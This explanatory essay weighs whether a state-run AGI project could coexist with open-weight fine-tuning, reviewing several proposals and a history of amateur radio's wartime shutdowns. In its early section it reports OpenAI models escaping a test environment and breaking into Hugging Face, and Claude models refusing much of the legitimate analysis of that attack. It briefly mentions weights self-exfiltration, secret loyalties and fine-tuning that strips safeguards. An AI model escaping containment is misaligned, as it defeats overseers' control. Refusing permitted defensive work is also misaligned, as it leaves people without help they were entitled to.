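# Could a centralized government AGI project coexist with a thriving open-weight fine-tuning ecosystem?

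## What a government AGI project and an open-weight ecosystem are

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A government AGI project is a single effort to build it, run or directed by a state. Some proposals would classify the work and keep the resulting models from the public. In an open-weight ecosystem, by contrast, developers publish finished models for anyone to download, and thousands of companies, researchers and hobbyists modify them and share the results.

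A government AGI project and an open-weight ecosystem need the same chips and many of the same researchers. A state that gathers frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) into one project therefore has to decide how to treat everyone who works with open-weight models. It could shut them down or leave them alone, and it might also find that it needs them.

### From a training run to an adapted copy

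A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the model produces nonsense. The developer feeds it text, compares its guess at each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model and change it.

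This long first run produces a base model, which others can adapt. Few organisations can afford to train one. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, estimated in 2025 that the United States would need several clusters, each with at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, to lead in open models.

The developer then chooses what to release. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through a hosted service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that it traditionally covers the code and training data as well, so that outsiders could rebuild the model from scratch. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases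 and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how two other companies used GLM-5.2 after Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its weights. Nvidia, the American chip maker, made and published a "quantized" copy, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs faster. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download weights. Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then used Nvidia's copy of GLM-5.2 to help work out how the intrusion had happened.

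Nvidia's copy is a derivative, meaning a model made by adapting another model's published weights. This kind of compression leaves a model's abilities roughly unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples or tasks. If Hugging Face had wanted a permanent in-house model for investigating incidents, it could have trained GLM-5.2 further on records of its own past incidents and kept the result to itself.

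Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Özcan and colleagues write that this takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes do it by accident. The original developer can do little about it afterwards, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Licences offer limited protection. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open models, but people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

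Once the weights are downloaded, somebody still has to run the model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls weights on their own "inert" because most people can do nothing with them without chips, engineers and software. Hosting therefore includes both storing the weights for download, as Hugging Face does, and running the model on rented machines and selling access to its answers. Both services are control points, where a state can block an activity without having to act against each user.

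Distillation transfers some of a strong model's abilities to another model without access to the strong model's weights. A developer sends the strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains the other model on them. Any closed model that the public can query is exposed to this. A classified model that only cleared staff can use is much less exposed, which is one practical reason a government might want its project to have no outside customers.

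### The forms a government project can take

People often call this "nationalization", a word that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns can obscure as much as it clarifies. The main problem is that the word blurs the difference between owning a company and controlling what it does. This distinction also comes up in the discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government might gain influence over AI labs. A state may own shares in a company but have no say over which models it releases, or may decide who gets access to the models without owning any shares.

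In the United States, government ownership of the leading labs was only a proposal in 2026. President Trump spoke warmly in June of making the public a partner in the companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies give five percent of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A holding of that size would bring in money but would not normally let the government direct research. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still calling for a full takeover.

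A classified programme would go further, with state employees or contractors building the models in secret, as in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As of December 2026, the public record does not establish whether any country has such a programme. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence either way, because outsiders could not distinguish a well-run secret programme from no programme.

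A consortium would pool the chips and staff of several firms or countries in one body. Tan and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly, and an "Airbus for AI". Both were still proposals when the paper was written, and no consortium of the leading American firms runs an AGI project today.

Some governments closely direct private firms, though the degree varies. Tan and colleagues call this "state-corporate fusion" and cite China's AI programmes and parts of the United Arab Emirates' strategy as examples. American practice is looser and less consistent. The Department of War clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of the company's AI, and that summer the government briefly barred overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On September 29, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and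 the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Washington has strong powers over these firms and uses some of those powers, but it has not combined the firms into one project.

The US government openly runs the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). It is probably the closest thing the US has to a central AI programme, though its stated purpose is faster science, not AGI. State-backed models do not have to be secret. One example is Sweden's GPT-SW3, which was developed because ChatGPT handled Swedish and other Nordic languages badly.

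### How large the open-weight ecosystem is

At the end of November 2026, Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models and a million datasets, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the company's autumn report. Downloads are concentrated in a small fraction of the site's models. Hugging Face's summer report, which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 85.6% of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times since they were published. Just 1.5% of model repositories, the folders in which developers publish models, accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

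Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, leads in downloads by a wide margin. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Alibaba's models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in the previous six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. The periods do not quite match, and downloads do not measure the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same small models repeatedly, as Hugging Face (2026) acknowledged in its spring report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) therefore used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, instead of the public counters. Alibaba's lead is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the absolute numbers may be unreliable.

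Counts of derivatives vary even more. Hugging Face's summer figures, which Constellation Research quotes, put Qwen at 151,448 derivatives and Google at 82,506. Other counts of Qwen derivatives from the same year look like this:

| When (2026) | Qwen derivatives | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| March | over 113,000 | Qwen family, in Hugging Face's spring report |
| March | over 200,000 | every model tagged Qwen, same report |
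| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face's summer report, via Constellation Research |
| August | over 300,000 | Alibaba's own statement, via Rai |
| 1 December | over 170,000 | Hugging Face's autumn report, via 凤凰网 |

Hugging Face's narrower counts are consistent with each other. Its summer report gave a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, which would raise the total from 151,448 at the end of July to about 175,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's number is twice Hugging Face's for the same month and presumably uses a broader definition. A strict definition would lower all of these counts. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts a derivative only if it names a parent model on the report's list and has more than five downloads, and it excludes copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

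The best evidence on commercial use comes from surveys and traffic data. In the September 2026 edition of its report, Mozilla found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often, by 12 percentage points, so some of that use is experimental. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, eight of the ten busiest models in August were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate the use of open models, because they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Vercel, which hosts web applications, found that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on its platform in June, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

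The same article says that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, deploy models on Hugging Face. In the spring, Hugging Face reported that over 30% of them had verified accounts. The newer figure includes companies' private models as well as open ones, so it doesn't show how many firms use open weights. Taken together, the evidence suggests that open models are now ordinary business tools, usually used alongside closed ones.

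### Suppression, dependence and undercutting

A state and an open activity can be related in three ways. The state can suppress the activity, shutting it down by banning it or restricting a control point. It can depend on the activity for tools, skills or supplies that it does not produce itself. Or the activity can undercut the state, removing an advantage by giving everyone else what the state was trying to keep scarce.

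One government can easily fit all three of these categories at once, because it deals with many models and many users. The United States came close in 2025 and 2026. Tan and colleagues note that its national laboratories used GPT-NeoX, a project of the open research group EleutherAI, and gave it some support. This was a mild form of dependence, and American industry depended more heavily on open models, including foreign ones. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻.

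Undercutting had also begun. Rai judged that export controls on chips and AI systems, including the brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5, did not appear to be slowing Chinese competitors. A foreign customer who lost access to an American closed model could download a Chinese open model, though it might be somewhat weaker.

Some people in Washington called for suppression, in the form of restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Mozilla records that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. If the ban had passed, the laboratories could still have used GPT-NeoX and customers abroad could still have downloaded Qwen, so all three relations would have existed at the same time.

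### A test of coexistence

Coexistence has to mean more than survival. Copies of published weights sit on private hard disks around the world, so some fine-tuning would outlast almost any law, and a test that a few hobbyists could pass would be useless. A government AGI project and an open-weight ecosystem coexist if all of the following hold over the same period:

- strong new open base models keep appearing;
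- adapting, hosting and sharing them stays lawful and practical;
- the project keeps the lead and the secrets it exists to have.

New base models matter because users move on quickly. Hugging Face estimated that active engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. The strongest open models have come from well-funded private companies, and Tan and colleagues point out that a company like Meta can stop releasing them at any time. A government project could cut off the supply of new models without banning anything, by hiring those companies' researchers or absorbing the companies.

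The word "practical" is there for a similar reason. In Mozilla's survey, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing power, which 27% of developers named. If a state project bought a large share of the available chips, fine-tuning could stay legal but become too expensive for many who do it now.

The lead the project needs depends on its purpose. Hugging Face's autumn report put the best open models two to five months behind closed models of similar performance, though the size of the gap is disputed. A few months might be enough to repair vulnerable software before attackers find the flaws. But the project could not keep a dangerous ability from rival states for a decade if open developers reproduced it within months.

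An open-weight ecosystem needs strong open models, while the government project needs to stay ahead of them. The two can therefore coexist only if the government's lead is large enough for its purpose but small enough that companies still find open models worth building on. For some purposes, no such lead may exist.

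## Proposals for a single AGI project and what they leave to open models

Proposals for a single AGI project focus mostly on who should build the system and how to guard it. The best-known one addresses published weights only in a footnote, and two later ones set no policy on them. The effect of these proposals on open-weight developers therefore depends on their plans for chips, licences and access to finished models.

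### A merged lab or a government one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most influential forecast of a state-run project. In "The Project," chapter IV of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, without needing to nationalize the labs outright. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The Pentagon would work with the venture much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and work under constant monitoring, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

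The weights would stay in data centres under the government's physical protection, though Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would legally own them. The project would first focus on defence against cyberattacks, drones and engineered diseases. Once the danger had passed, companies inside and outside the venture would sell civilian versions, as Boeing used what it had learned from the B-47 and B-52 bombers to build the 707 airliner.

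In a footnote on open source, Aschenbrenner argues against publishing everything, because China would get American superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) for free and could run it on more hardware, and terrorists and hostile states would get the weapons it could design. He also thinks people overrate open source, since training will soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the key methods are now trade secrets. But he expects developers to release open models that are "a couple years behind" the frontier, so that the benefits spread.

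This would be coexistence, but a much more limited kind than exists now. Hugging Face estimates that the best open models in autumn 2026 were two to five months behind comparable closed ones. A two-year gap would mean either that the project had pulled far ahead or that somebody had held open developers back. Aschenbrenner doesn't say which he expects, or whether the project would publish its own old models. He also wants the United States to build a nonproliferation regime and enforce it on other countries if necessary. Chinese companies publish many of the most widely used open weights, so the regime would eventually have to deal with them.

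Aschenbrenner's timetable has not run out yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review of his forecasts, found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he forecast. Nor had the government set up a project under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over private industry for national defence.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The quoted sentence leaves open who would hold the weights, who could use the models and what would happen to models that other people publish. The comparison suggests strict secrecy, but thousands of companies already use earlier AI models, a situation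 the Manhattan Project did not face with its technology.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a project might work, without taking a position on whether it should exist. The government would build AGI under its direct control. Before each major step, such as starting a large training run or letting staff use the finished model for research, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a given use. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approved the step. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks.

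So the project would hold the weights, and the users she discusses are its own researchers and the government. She doesn't discuss releasing a model to the public. She treats any escape of the weights as a security failure, since a foreign state might steal them or a model might copy itself out of the data centre. She wants the project to have emergency plans for a theft because stolen weights "cannot be unreleased". A project like this would be reluctant to publish weights for the same reason.

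In a footnote, she suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She calls this a de facto ban and adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows it. Of her points, this is probably the most worrying for open-weight developers. A hobbyist can fine-tune a small model on one machine, but training a competitive base model takes a large cluster like those the ATOM Project called for. The government could therefore end the American supply of strong new open models without passing any rule about open weights.

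She also describes chips with built-in networking limits, which would stop owners from combining them into large clusters. Her purpose is to help countries check that others are keeping to a treaty. These chips would block the training of large base models but still allow much fine-tuning, at least until the existing base models became outdated.

### Soft nationalization and shareholder ownership

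Writers use "soft nationalization" for several arrangements short of a takeover, including the kind of government influence that Cheng and Katzke analysed in 2024, equity stakes and profit-sharing. In these arrangements, the companies keep the weights and continue to sell access on terms that the government can influence. That influence can be coercive. In 2026 the Senate Banking Committee published a statement by two Democratic senators on reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic if it didn't accept his terms.

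The effect on published weights depends on which powers the government uses. A small shareholding might have no effect. An order that gave officials a veto over releases could stop a company from publishing any weights, and the government could easily extend such an order from closed labs to open ones.

As an alternative to nationalization of either kind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. "Open" here refers to the investors, not the models. The weights would be company property, and Bostrom suggests that the company could keep some of them abroad so that the US government couldn't seize everything at once. Customers would buy products, and the host government could block unsafe ones or halt development until the company met its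 standards. Bostrom proposes no policy on published weights. The closest he comes is a remark that an AGI company might offer some tools or models free or at cost so that people who own no shares don't resent it.

Bostrom doesn't decide between one company and several. Having several would change little for open developers, because the present market already looks roughly like that. For the single-company case, he describes a law that would forbid anyone to run an AGI project without a licence, which the government would grant only to the official firm. The government could also restrict rivals' access to advanced chips. If the law defined an AGI project broadly enough to include large open training runs, it would shut out open developers as completely as a Manhattan Project would. Bostrom accepts this in general terms, writing that the options for suppressing competitors are about the same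 under his model as under a government project.

Bostrom's fairness argument rests on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned a nationalized project in equal parts and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the figure for share ownership worldwide is around 0.90 to 0.92, which would make his model slightly less unequal. The difference is small, and he extrapolated the second figure from data on wealth. The comparison also leaves out people who can use AI without owning shares, such as a programmer in Nairobi who can download and adapt an open model today.

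### Forethought's case against a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is more systematic than any of these proposals in comparing a single project with several. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note. They use "centralizing" to mean merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

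The first argument for a single project is that it would remove the rivals that give labs a reason to rush and neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete with each other and regulation could slow down separate labs. Competition also sometimes improves safety, since labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

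A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western chips should speed up American work and lengthen the lead, which would let the United States slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralizing its own effort or blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had presented the project to the public as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically hard even with a comfortable lead.

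They are more confident about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one lab has now, work more closely with the government, and have fewer outsiders able to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have little reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would get worse AI. Davidson and Hadshar worry about a coup by the small group in charge. They also worry that someone could train secret loyalties into the models and that nobody outside would have the skill to notice.

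Information security is the usual argument for centralizing, but here too they find that centralizing could help or hurt. One project has fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences, but it is also a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. They conclude that one project would probably keep the weights from weaker thieves but might not keep them from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them.

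They tentatively think centralizing would be bad on balance, because they have seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the risk was much higher might prefer a single project that could pause without losing to a domestic rival. The security argument looks like the weakest part of their case. They assume the government could protect several labs well enough, but a thief only has to get into the worst-defended one. They admit they aren't experts on this.

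Surprisingly, Davidson and Hadshar leave published weights out of their comparison. Open models give outsiders some access to AI that no project can revoke, which is directly relevant to the concentration of power. They also spread capabilities without theft, which weakens the benefit that Davidson and Hadshar see in better security.

### Letting companies fine-tune the project's models

Forethought suggests a way for companies to keep adapting models under a single project. The project would do only the expensive first training run and the safety tests. It would then have to share models close to the best available with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and compete to sell access.

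The note doesn't explain how this would work in practice. The project could keep the weights and run the fine-tuning itself, on data that the companies send in. Or it could give copies of the weights to the licensed companies, but then thieves could steal them from any of those companies too. A project set up largely to prevent theft would presumably keep the weights.

This arrangement might be good enough for many businesses. A bank that wants a model trained on its own documents could choose between competing suppliers, and the underlying model might be better than anything it can download now. Smaller developers who adapt models would do much worse. Because fine-tuning can remove safeguards, the project would want to test each adapted model before anyone sold it, and a large software firm can afford that more easily than a graduate student can. Most models on Hugging Face have very few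 users, and hardly any of their creators would go through a licensing process to reach so few people.

The project would also decide what people could use the models for. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff could switch to an open model when Claude refused to help. If every available model had come from one project under one set of rules, the staff would have had to ask for an exemption during the emergency.

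Davidson and Hadshar raise a more general objection themselves. Licensed fine-tuning would depend on policy, "not competitive survival", so the government could more easily reverse it. When several companies sell AI, one that cuts off its customers loses them to the others. A single project that did so would lose some revenue and perhaps some goodwill, but its licensees would have nowhere else to go. A new administration, or one frightened by a serious attack, could end the scheme.

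A company can leave the market and a government can cancel a licence, but nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them. This is why fine-tuners value weights and why a security agency would prefer licences. I doubt that any contract could satisfy both, because the agency wants the power to revoke access and the fine-tuners want to be sure that nobody has that power.

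Another of Forethought's ideas, intended for a world with several projects, might offer a compromise. The leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" of its best one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The rivals would get models about a year behind if the leader's effective compute grew tenfold each year, or about six months behind if it grew a hundredfold.

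Although Forethought doesn't propose this, a government could use the same rule for publication and release each model once its best one was a factor of ten ahead. Fine-tuners would get a regular supply of base models, and each release would be permanent even if a later government stopped releasing new ones. China would also get every release, so the rule would suit a project that needs a lead of a year or so, but not one that must keep an ability secret indefinitely.

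### The 2026 argument over nationalization

By the summer of 2026, American politicians were openly debating public ownership of AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Fortune (2026), it would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. President Trump's talk of a partnership with the companies suggested a similar approach, and the Cato Institute (2026) noted that his administration had taken stakes in over 20 companies since the previous year.

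Ackerman, the journalist who called for a full takeover in October, wants to go much further. After some readers took his column as a plea for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. His best argument is that a democracy should not leave AI to a few owners, whether or not it is as dangerous as the industry says. Executives compare AI to the atomic bomb, and Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to raise their share prices.

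Aschenbrenner has very different politics but reaches a similar conclusion. He argues in Situational Awareness that courts, elections and officers' duty to refuse illegal orders have long kept the government's weapons in check, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Ackerman had already described a method in Forever Wars' 2025 article *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He suggested that when the AI bubble bursts and the companies ask for help, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make itself their priority customer, pay them almost nothing and put the failing ones into receivership. He acknowledges that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952 and that Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse the next year, but he hopes for inventive lawyers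 and different judges. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, so confiscation looks very unlikely under current law, though a cheap purchase during a crash is easier to imagine.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to small government stakes in AI firms as well as takeovers. He argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work, and that a government that owns part of some firms will end up choosing winners. He expects those firms to put their effort into pleasing officials. His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

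Thierer's more recent example is stronger because it involves a limited stake. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer implies that officials with a similar hold over an AI company could pressure it over its models' political output. His argument about competition is less convincing for frontier models. He contrasts state control with thousands of entrepreneurs, but only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and nationalizing those companies would replace an oligopoly.

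Neither Thierer nor Ackerman's 2025 plan mentions open weights, but open models partly serve the aims of both. They would survive a takeover of the American labs, so the public would still have the alternatives to government AI that Thierer wants. They also reduce the private owners' power that Ackerman complains about, without requiring a takeover.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that a large government stake in today's leading labs would give regulators a motive to protect the investment, and this objection should trouble open developers most. Free models take customers from those labs and hold down their prices, so a fund with half the stock of OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money whenever an open competitor improved. Officials could then cite security to call for restrictions on open weights, and it would be hard to tell how much the money had influenced them. Public ownership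 could also help open models, because a lab that doesn't need to make a profit can afford to give its weights away.

### Does preventing proliferation require restricting open weights?

Most arguments for a single project include preventing proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous abilities to hostile states, terrorists or criminals. Guarding one model achieves little if anyone can download another that is just as good, so preventing proliferation may also require the government to restrict open weights, depending on timing.

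Suppose the project's model gains a dangerous ability, such as finding serious flaws in common software, and open models gain it L months later. Defenders need D months to prepare, in this case by finding and repairing the flaws. If L is longer than D, the defenders are ready when open models catch up, and the project has served its purpose without any restriction on open models. If L is shorter, attackers have D − L months to use the ability against people who aren't ready.

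With open models five months behind, a three-month repair programme would finish in time, but a two-year one would leave 19 months of exposure. For help with making a biological weapon, D could be very long, because a country can't protect its population as quickly as a company can patch a server. The case for restriction is therefore much stronger for abilities that take a long time to defend against.

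Safeguards on open models add little extra time. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that bypassing them is trivial for bad actors, though they also credit open models with large benefits for innovation and privacy. Estimates of L therefore have to account for what an open model can do without its safeguards and after further training.

Even so, a restriction based on this reasoning would be fairly narrow. It would apply to models that reach a particular ability before defenders are ready, and it could end once defenders are ready. Most of the millions of models on Hugging Face would be far below the threshold. Fine-tuning would become a problem only if it could push a permitted base model past the threshold, and the government would then have to either police adapters or lower the limit for base models.

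Aschenbrenner's position is consistent on these terms because he assumes that open models will be about two years behind, which would leave time to prepare for many threats. If they are two to five months behind, his compromise fails for any threat that takes longer than that to defend against, and he would have to accept exposure to that threat or restrict newer open models.

A restriction also has to apply to the developers who determine L. If the strongest open models come from China, an American ban would remove the American ones and leave L unchanged. The project could try to increase L without a ban by taking the chips and researchers that open developers need. This could stop an American start-up from training its next model, but Alibaba could still publish one.

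## Amateur radio under wartime shutdown, 1912–1945

In both world wars the United States ordered amateur radio operators off the air and recruited thousands of them into the armed forces. Amateurs built their own stations at home and exchanged messages in Morse code, at first over a few miles and later across oceans. The government saw them as a nuisance in peacetime and a possible security risk in wartime, but they had skills the military lacked. The shutdowns appear to have worked well, so they are a good case for studying the conditions that suppression needs.

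### The wavelengths nobody wanted

Before 1912 anyone in the United States could transmit. Most transmitters used an electric spark, which spread the signal across so many wavelengths that nearby stations drowned each other out. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, writes that many amateurs deliberately interfered with government and commercial messages. The amateurs replied that the Navy should buy tunable receivers. Their side comes mostly from their national association, the American Radio Relay League. According to its history, ARRL (1965), Congress considered several bills between 1906 and 1911 that would have ended the hobby, and the Navy urged one that would have made radio a government monopoly. Amateur clubs helped block them, with support from the Marconi company, which had its own reasons to oppose the Navy.

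The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) limited noncommercial private stations to wavelengths of 200 metres or less and to one kilowatt of power, or half a kilowatt near a naval or military station. Engineers at the time valued long waves and thought short waves were nearly useless, so amateurs were left with the wavelengths considered least valuable.

Two other provisions mattered more once war came. Every licence had to state the station's owner and location, and every licence let the president close the station "in time of war or public peril or disaster", or hand it to a government department in return for compensation. Anyone who transmitted illegally could be fined up to $500 and lose the equipment. People who only listened needed no licence.

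The limits slowed the amateurs down for about three years. Hiram Percy Maxim, an inventor, and Clarence Tuska, a student, founded the American Radio Relay League in 1914 so that members could pass messages from station to station across distances that no single station could cover. In February 1917, members relayed a message from the East Coast to the West Coast and a reply back in an hour and twenty minutes.

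### The closure of April 1917

On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson used his power under the Act to issue *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917). The order directed the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowed it to close all the others. The Navy took over 59 commercial stations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

Licensed amateurs received a letter ordering them to close their stations at once. They had to lower their antennas to the ground, disconnect their receivers as well as their transmitters, and return a form confirming they had done so. Anyone who didn't return it could expect an investigation. *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of early amateur radio, reports that in Buffalo, New York, the governor assigned the county sheriff and the police to find and dismantle amateur stations, and that they had closed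 more than 300 by mid-April. The city also set up a listening station to locate anyone still transmitting.

The listening station was necessary because the licence records were incomplete. The League complained in these years about hundreds of boys with cheap spark coils, most of them unlicensed. The police could look up a licensed amateur's address, but had to trace the others through their signals, antennas or neighbours.

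Meanwhile the Navy was short of radio operators. An officer at the New York Navy Yard asked Maxim for 500 within ten days and got them, then asked for another 2,000. The League estimates that 3,500 to 4,000 amateurs served in the war, out of just over 6,000 in the country. These figures are rough, because nobody fully tabulated the records and the League had reason to be generous. It is easier to believe that amateurs were in demand because they needed less training. Tuska, who ran radio training for the Army's Air Service, said that he could prepare an amateur in as little as a hundred hours, while a man with no experience took fifteen or sixteen weeks.

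### The Navy's attempt to keep its monopoly

The Navy wanted control of commercial radio before the United States entered the war. In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, backed a bill to remove private companies from communication between ships and shore. He argued that a single owner would end interference and duplication, and that the government should own the stations before any hostilities began. Officials also worried about foreign control, because the largest American radio company was a subsidiary of British Marconi. Howeth reports that the League vigorously supported the bill, while every other amateur association opposed it.

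Congress had not acted by the time war came. In April 1917 another bill proposed to turn all American radio over to the Navy, and this time Maxim went to Washington and obtained an exemption for amateurs. The League seems to have cared much more about whether its members could go back on the air than about who owned commercial radio.

During the war the Navy bought most of the commercial coastal stations. A month after the armistice, Daniels asked Congress to make the arrangement permanent. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of spending government money on the stations after a committee had refused to approve the purchase. On the last day of the hearings, every witness except a student from New Jersey opposed the bill, according to the newspaper report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*.

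The League sent a card asking for help to the family of every amateur who had held a licence when the war began, and thousands of letters reached Congress. Some came from mothers whose sons had died in the war. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill.

The League's history mostly credits these letters. Howeth, a retired Navy captain, credits Marconi, which led the opposition, and the Republican victory in the November 1918 elections. He adds that the Navy had already largely satisfied the amateurs by amending the bill. His account is probably more accurate, since the angriest exchange at the hearings was about the purchase of commercial stations. The amateurs won partly because a large company wanted the same result. Open-weight developers also have corporate allies, including Nvidia and the many firms that use open models.

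### The staged return

Amateur radio stayed closed after the fighting ended on November 11, 1918. On April 12, 1919, the Navy allowed amateurs to listen again, while keeping the ban on transmitting until the president officially declared peace. In August it postponed the reopening again, and its assistant secretary, Franklin D. Roosevelt, told League officials that he did not know why.

Representative William Greene then introduced a resolution asking the Navy to explain the delay. After a month without a result, he introduced a second one directing the Navy to lift the ban. The Navy lifted it on September 26, more than ten months after the armistice. The League announced that Congress had ordered the reopening, but there is no mention of a vote in its account. Political pressure clearly mattered, whether or not Congress voted.

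All the old licences had expired, so the Commerce Department let applicants use provisional call signs while they waited for new licences. Much of the equipment was still in attics and basements, under government seal, and amateurs were transmitting again by the end of November.

### Hobbyists show what short waves can do

The amateurs soon made their leftover wavelengths valuable. In February 1921, about two dozen American stations transmitted on prearranged nights while some 250 British amateurs listened. The listeners could not confirm any reception, partly because their receivers emitted signals that jammed one another.

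For the next attempt, that December, the League sent Paul Godley, an American receiver designer, to a tent at Ardrossan on the Scottish coast. He heard 26 North American stations. Seven used spark, and the other nineteen used the newer continuous-wave method, in which a vacuum tube puts the power into a narrow signal. Nearly all of those nineteen ran on much less than a kilowatt. One station, 1BCG in Connecticut, got a complete twelve-word message across. RSGB's *Transatlantic Tests 2* reproduces the message from Godley's log.

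A year later, listeners in Europe heard 316 American stations. These signals were still at around 200 metres, at the edge of the range open to amateurs. More important, on November 27, 1923, two Connecticut amateurs held the first two-way conversation across the Atlantic with Léon Deloy, an amateur in Nice, at about 100 metres. Other radio users then rushed to claim short wavelengths. After negotiations with the Commerce Department, the amateurs had five bands between 4 and 200 metres.

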